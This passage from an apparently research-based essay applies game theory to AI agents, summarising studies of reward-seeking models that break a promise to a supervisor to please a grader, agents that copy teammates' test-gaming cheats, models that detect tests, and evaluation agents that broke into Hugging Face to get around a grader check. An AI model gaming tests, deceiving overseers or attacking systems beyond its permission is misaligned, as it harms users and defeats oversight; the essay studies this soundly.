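These figures aren't comparable with those from the first 100 races, because the costs, the starting positions and, most importantly, the weights all changed. Toaz and colleagues varied the attacker's weights on boundaries and closeness over a range that starts at zero, to test how each method performs with badly chosen weights. A weighted-sum car with no weight on boundaries isn't penalized for leaving the track. The algorithm uses the attacker's weights only when it falls back on a weighted sum, so bad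 weights affect it less. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm is less sensitive to bad weights, but it doesn't show that the algorithm beats a weighted sum with good ones.

Although the cars didn't collide in these simulations, Toaz and colleagues found weights that led to collisions with both methods. They used a search tool that looks for the boundary between weights that succeed and weights that fail. Depending on the starting arrangement, the weighted-sum car avoided collisions for an estimated 91 to 94% of the possible weights, and the adjusting car for 97 to 100%. The difference was larger for passing, where the weighted-sum car succeeded for 47 to 68% of the weights and the adjusting car for 87 to more than 99%.

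## 2025 and 2026: agents whose costs are learned, not given

In the simulated races, researchers wrote each car's cost tables themselves. Nobody writes such tables for language models or other trained agents, so a designer must work out what the agents are minimizing before checking whether they have a potential and finding its minimum.

### Inferring costs from play

One way to learn agents' costs is to pay the agents and watch how they respond. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal that observes a repeated game, sends the players signals and makes payments that depend on their actions. The principal doesn't know the players' preferences at the start, but if they use any no-regret algorithms, it can learn those preferences to any chosen precision in a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the game. It can then steer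 the players to an equilibrium of its choice.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) makes clear what such a principal can learn. To find out how player i compares its actions when the others play y, the principal pays the others enough to keep them close to y. It then varies its payments to player i to estimate, for each action a, the gap

cᵢ(a, y) − min_b cᵢ(b, y),

which is how much more a costs than the player's best action. The gaps determine the player's costs up to a constant that depends on y. That constant is the nonstrategic part.

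The gaps are enough to run the four-cycle test, find the potential's lowest point and calculate margins. But a designer can't use them to determine whether the drivers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because they are the same in the original careful/fast table as in the version that adds 2 to a driver's cost whenever the other driver is careful.

The designer can find that out only by giving a driver some influence over the other's behavior. In the original table, a fast driver has a cost of 0 if the other driver is careful and 2 if the other is fast, so it would accept an added cost of up to 2 to make the other careful. In the altered table, it would accept no added cost.

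A designer who only observes the agents, without paying them, learns less. Suppose a driver chooses by the log-linear rule, which adds random noise, and goes fast 73% of the time. Its cost gap could be 1 with a noise level of 1, or 2 with a noise level of 2. The designer knows each player's gaps only up to a scale factor, but can still find the pure equilibria because they don't depend on the scale.

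A designer who knows the separate costs is in a better position. *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (2020) considers players who know the payoff vectors but not how the others value them. If the drivers use weighted sums, a driver who slows down for a fast opponent must weight risk more than twice as heavily as progress. Observing enough such choices narrows down the weights, and the weights and vectors together give the whole cost table, including the nonstrategic part. This works only if the vectors contain everything the agent cares about.

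### Aims that the designer did not specify

Training can give an agent aims that nobody specified. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves identically to one that shares the developers' aims.

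To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed by training two copies of it on different sets of synthetic documents. One set implied that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

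| | Grader said to reward task completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier snapshot breaks promise** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Later snapshot breaks promise** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the later snapshots also chose the grader's preferred style more often, such as which kind of loop to write. When the documents put two authorities other than the grader in conflict, the results changed little over the run. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to strengthen the effect, because following the grader scores well in many environments.

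The effect may depend on the model or the training. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also show that some models recognise the set-up as a test and choose the answer they think an evaluator wants.

Reward-seeking matters for a designer who adjusts costs during training. Suppose a car still wants to save time and believes that only a grader charges the toll of 1.5 on fast driving. If the car expects the toll with probability q, going fast saves it 1 − 1.5q on average, so it's careful only when q is above 2/3. In training, where the toll always applies, careful/careful is the only equilibrium. On a road where two such cars expect no grader, they play the original game without the toll, and both go fast.

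Such a change may not show up in the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks a trait with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor ω, and s scores how strongly the output shows the trait, then the trait's average level changes by the covariance of ω and s. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of the others by 0.8. The covariance is 0.1, so the share of answers that mention the grader rises from 50% to 60%. This can happen even if training rewards those answers for something other than the mention. In the paper's simulations, settings with identical reward curves had different trait curves.

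Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures instead of correcting the resulting behaviour.

### Situations outside the training

A designer can train agents in only some of the situations they will meet. *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) models an agent that behaves as trained in those situations and follows its own preferences elsewhere. Training also changes these preferences. The agent settles on new ones that minimize a weighted average of its losses under the old preferences and the new ones.

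In an example with squared losses and equal weights, a car's preferred speed is 1 unit higher than its designer would like, and the designer can train it in half of all situations. If the designer trains it to drive at exactly the right speed, its preferred speed falls to 0.5 units too fast, and it drives at that speed in the other half. If the designer trains it to drive 0.2 units too slowly, the excess in the other half falls to 0.4. The average squared error over all situations drops from 0.125 to 0.1, so the designer gets a better result with some over-correction.

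This benefit of training relies on preferences carrying over from one situation to another. Gao and Wolitzky show that it disappears if the agent's preferences can vary arbitrarily across situations, and the designer should then simply train the right action wherever possible. They also find that an agent with more flexible preferences can be worse for the designer, unless the designer knows which preferences are possible and full alignment is among them.

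Fixed weights may also be the wrong thing to instil. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers an agent that balances a task against good conduct. The choice is a trade-off in situations where people sometimes reward each action, but good conduct becomes a constraint in situations where they never reward the task action. An agent with fixed weights chooses by a logistic rule, which never gives an action zero probability. Larger weights bring the agent closer to obeying the constraint but distort its trade-offs, so even the best weights fall short when both kinds of situation occur. Agents that learn the balance from people avoid this problem, but what they learn can wear off, because in the model each later exposure to a sandbox environment pushes them back towards the task action.

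### One agent's cheating changes another's

Agents can also change their behaviour in response to other agents without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete, so an agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated. In many conditions, the agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected.

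| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| **No teammates** | 7% |
| **Only honest work in the record** | 4% |
| **A teammate's accepted cheat** | 94% |
| **An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance** | 68% |
| **A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them** | 34% |

These figures come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Every other OpenAI model in the experiments, and two open models, also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat.

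Cheating also spread without being labelled as accepted. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12%. No agent cheated on the networks' second problem, although in a different experiment cheating did carry over to a new problem within the same conversation.

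A small game shows the main pattern. An agent that cheats gains g, plus a further s if its partner also cheats, but incurs a cost c in expected penalties or reluctance. An honest agent has a cost of zero.

| | Partner honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent honest** | 0, 0 | 0, c − g |
| **Agent cheats** | c − g, 0 | c − g − s, c − g − s |

Cheating is dominant if c is below g, and honesty is dominant if c is above g + s. If c is between g and g + s, there are two pure equilibria, one where both agents are honest and one where both cheat. A designer who tests an agent alone finds that any c above g stops the cheating. With g = 1 and s = 2, a cost of 1.5 would pass that test, but ruling out mutual cheating takes a cost above 3.

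The game has an exact potential for all values of g, c and s. The potential is 0 when both agents are honest, c − g when one cheats and 2(c − g) − s when both do. Mutual cheating minimizes it whenever c is below g + s/2, which is 2 in the example. When c is 1.5, agents that make occasional mistakes would therefore end up cheating most of the time, even if they started out honest.

Joint Pareto optimality doesn't help here, because between g and g + s, mutual cheating leaves both agents better off than mutual honesty and is the only jointly Pareto-optimal outcome. The person who wanted working code isn't a player, so their losses don't appear in the table.

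Vaid's results allow rough estimates of c − g and s. In one experiment, the record contained between zero and three accepted cheats. If agents follow the log-linear rule and cheat with probability p when they see none, then c − g is ln[(1 − p)/p] in units of the noise level, and the shift in the odds after one cheat gives s.

| | Cheat after seeing none | Cheat after seeing one | c − g | s | Potential lowest when |
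|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-5.6-luna** | 44% | 96% | 0.2 | 3.4 | Both cheat |
| **gpt-4.1** | 9% | 86% | 2.3 | 4.1 | Both honest, narrowly |
| **gpt-5.6-terra** | 17% | 58% | 1.6 | 1.9 | Both honest |

On these estimates, c lies between g and g + s for all three models, so any pairing of them would have two equilibria.

The game greatly simplifies the experiments. The agents didn't choose simultaneously in pairs, and most of the cheats they saw were planted. The percentages average over problems that may differ in how tempting a cheat is. The first cheat in view also mattered far more than later ones. With three in view, gpt-4.1 cheated 94% of the time, only slightly more than with one.

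It's also unclear what s stands for. Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission. When lone agents were told in one sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence. But the record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. In that case, a teammate's cheat adds an action to the agent's table instead of lowering the cost of an existing one. Either way, a designer can discover the effect only by testing agents that can see other agents' work, as Vaid recommends.

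### Language models in two-by-two games

Vaid's agents had to infer what they would gain. In other experiments, researchers describe a game to a language model and ask it to choose. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turns entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each structured as one of six symmetric games. In one story, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same decision. The model recommends an action for each side without seeing any numbers, and Cobben and colleagues count how often the two actions together give the highest total payoff.

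All six games have exact potentials if their payoffs are symmetric. In that case, the two players have equal costs when they choose the same action, and when they choose different actions, swapping their actions swaps their costs, so the four-cycle sum is always zero. The benchmark therefore tests play in potential games, although Cobben and colleagues don't describe it that way.

| | Stories | Average rate of best outcome | Range over 15 models | Is the best outcome a pure equilibrium? |
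|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 490 | 47% | 2–98% | No |
| **Chicken** | 379 | 77% | 36–92% | Only in ties |
| **Stag hunt** | 317 | 57% | 20–85% | Yes |
| **Coordination** | 180 | 80% | 50–92% | Yes |
| **Battle of the sexes** | 141 | 47% | 23–68% | Yes |
| **No conflict** | 28 | 100% | 96–100% | Yes |

Chicken is the careful/fast game with a weight of 3 on risk. Battle of the sexes resembles the left/right game, but the players disagree about which side to match on. The models matched in 47% of cases in battle of the sexes, slightly below the 50% expected from random choices. They did better in the coordination game, partly because they picked whichever option came first. In a version with explicit payoffs, shuffling the order of the options lowered their success by 10.5 points.

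In the prisoner's dilemma stories, the models often avoided the only equilibrium. Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best outcome in 98% of them and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. We would expect players to avoid the equilibrium if they count some of the other side's costs as their own. In the careful/fast table, speeding up lowers a driver's own cost by 1 and raises the other driver's by 2, so a driver who weights the other's cost at more than 1/2 prefers to be careful.

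But the weight the models gave to the other side's interests varied with how the game was presented. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken rose by 7.7 points on average, and the best outcome became 10.6 points less common. When they gave only the payoffs, without the stories, the models chose the equilibrium action in the prisoner's dilemma about 91% of the time. A cost table inferred from one description of a game may therefore fail to predict play under another, even if the payoffs are the same.

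Cobben and colleagues also told six of the models that the players could exchange messages, sign contracts, agree on penalties, make side payments or follow a mediator's private recommendations. Each of the five changes raised the overall rate of best outcomes above its 62% baseline, with gains ranging from 3 percentage points for contracts to 31 for the mediator. In chicken, however, messages raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% of cases to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. Models that learned the other side would give way often went straight ahead.

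The mediator's success can't be due to incentives alone. Defecting is dominant in a prisoner's dilemma, so no player gains by following a recommendation to cooperate. Any improvement there came from models that followed the advice anyway. A designer could use this obedience, but it isn't an equilibrium, and an agent trained harder on its own payoff might stop obeying.

The benchmark is a limited guide to deployed agents. The models give advice in a single round and never bear the costs themselves. Each model also plays against a copy of itself. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the rate of best outcomes was 6 points lower on average.

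### A threshold for a whole population

A designer may be able to rule out a bad equilibrium among a thousand agents even though nobody can list all their joint actions. In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) tries to do this for the July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A mean-field game has so many players that each responds to a summary of the whole population instead of to particular opponents.

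The agents in Graber's model decide whether and when to join an attack. What matters most is π, their confidence that the grader checks how they obtained their answers. The agents in the incident already had a way to produce correct answers but doubted that the grader would accept them. Graber proves that no agent attacks, and that this is the only equilibrium, if π is below

π\*\* = η / (η + ψ + εaM̄).

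Here η is the hazard that agents associate with attacking, and M̄ is the peak number of agents. The term ψ measures how far a single attacker can alter the record that the grader would check, and εaM̄ measures how far the whole group can alter it.

Suppose η and ψ are both 1 and εa is 0.01. The threshold is then 1/3 with 100 agents and 1/14, or about 7%, with 1,200. If the agents put the chance of a check at 20%, a trial with 100 of them would be safe, but the theorem would not guarantee safety with 1,200. A small trial can make a large deployment look safer than it is, as can the tests of lone agents for cheating.

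In the cheating game, a more likely audit raises c and deters cheating. In Graber's model, a higher π gives agents more reason to attack, because they attack in order to influence or get around a check they believe exists. Announcing stricter checks could therefore make an attack more likely, unless the designer also puts the record out of reach or raises the perceived hazard. The agents' belief was also wrong. The published benchmark called for such a check, but OpenAI's own version of the grader didn't make it.

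Agents may join an attack at the same time without encouraging one another. In Graber's basic model, each new attacker gives the others a reason to wait, because it speeds up a discovery that will benefit everyone, which corresponds to a negative s. In the model, a sudden rush happens when a public discovery lowers the threshold for many agents at once. A designer who sees many agents misbehave at the same time therefore can't infer from this alone that misbehaviour is contagious. Vaid could infer contagion because the experiments controlled which agents saw a cheat.

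The theorem's main assumptions are that the agents are interchangeable, that they affect one another mainly through a shared public state, and that a decision to attack is practically irreversible. Irreversibility fits the incident well, since only 28 of 684 attackers stopped while they were still running. Interchangeability fits only part of the population, because a few coordinating agents made the discoveries that the others acted on. Graber states that the model can't explain when those discoveries came.

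The threshold holds whatever the agents' rate of discovery or concern for the group, so Graber presents it as a safeguard that doesn't require knowing what the agents are like. But π and η are the agents' beliefs, so a designer who wants to keep π below the threshold still has to find out what the agents believe.

### Would an approximate potential be enough?

One could reply that designers don't need exact costs or an exact potential. With small errors in the estimated costs, or a small α in a Markov game, the predicted outcome is still close to an equilibrium. The game among trained agents might be close enough to a potential game for such bounds to be useful.

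The cheating game and Cobben and colleagues' games already have an exact potential, because they are symmetric two-by-two games, but the designer doesn't know where its lowest point is. In the cheating game, the lowest point moves from mutual honesty to mutual cheating when c falls below g + s/2, and a designer who has tested agents only alone knows nothing about s. For gpt-4.1, the estimate of s is 4.1, while honesty's advantage for an agent that has seen no cheat is 2.3. An error bound wide enough to cover 4.1 would allow the lowest point to be at either mutual honesty or mutual cheating.

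To use the bounds, a designer would have to measure how much each agent saves by switching actions. The measurements would have to cover different conditions, because the savings vary with factors such as what the other agents are doing, whether the agent expects a grader, how the task is worded and how many agents there are. The error that matters is the largest difference between these savings and the changes in a candidate potential. For a Markov game, the designer would also need to measure savings from switching whole policies, including ones that the agents rarely use. Kalanther and colleagues' method limits this to switches from the predicted equilibrium. But it trains each agent's best reply on the reward that the designer wrote, which may not be what a reward-seeking agent pursues after training.

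Rare actions are hard to measure. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat in any of the 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, but at 95% confidence its true rate under those conditions could still be as high as about 3.5%. In a network of 256 agents, that rate would mean about nine cheats per round, while Vaid's networks started with a single planted cheater.
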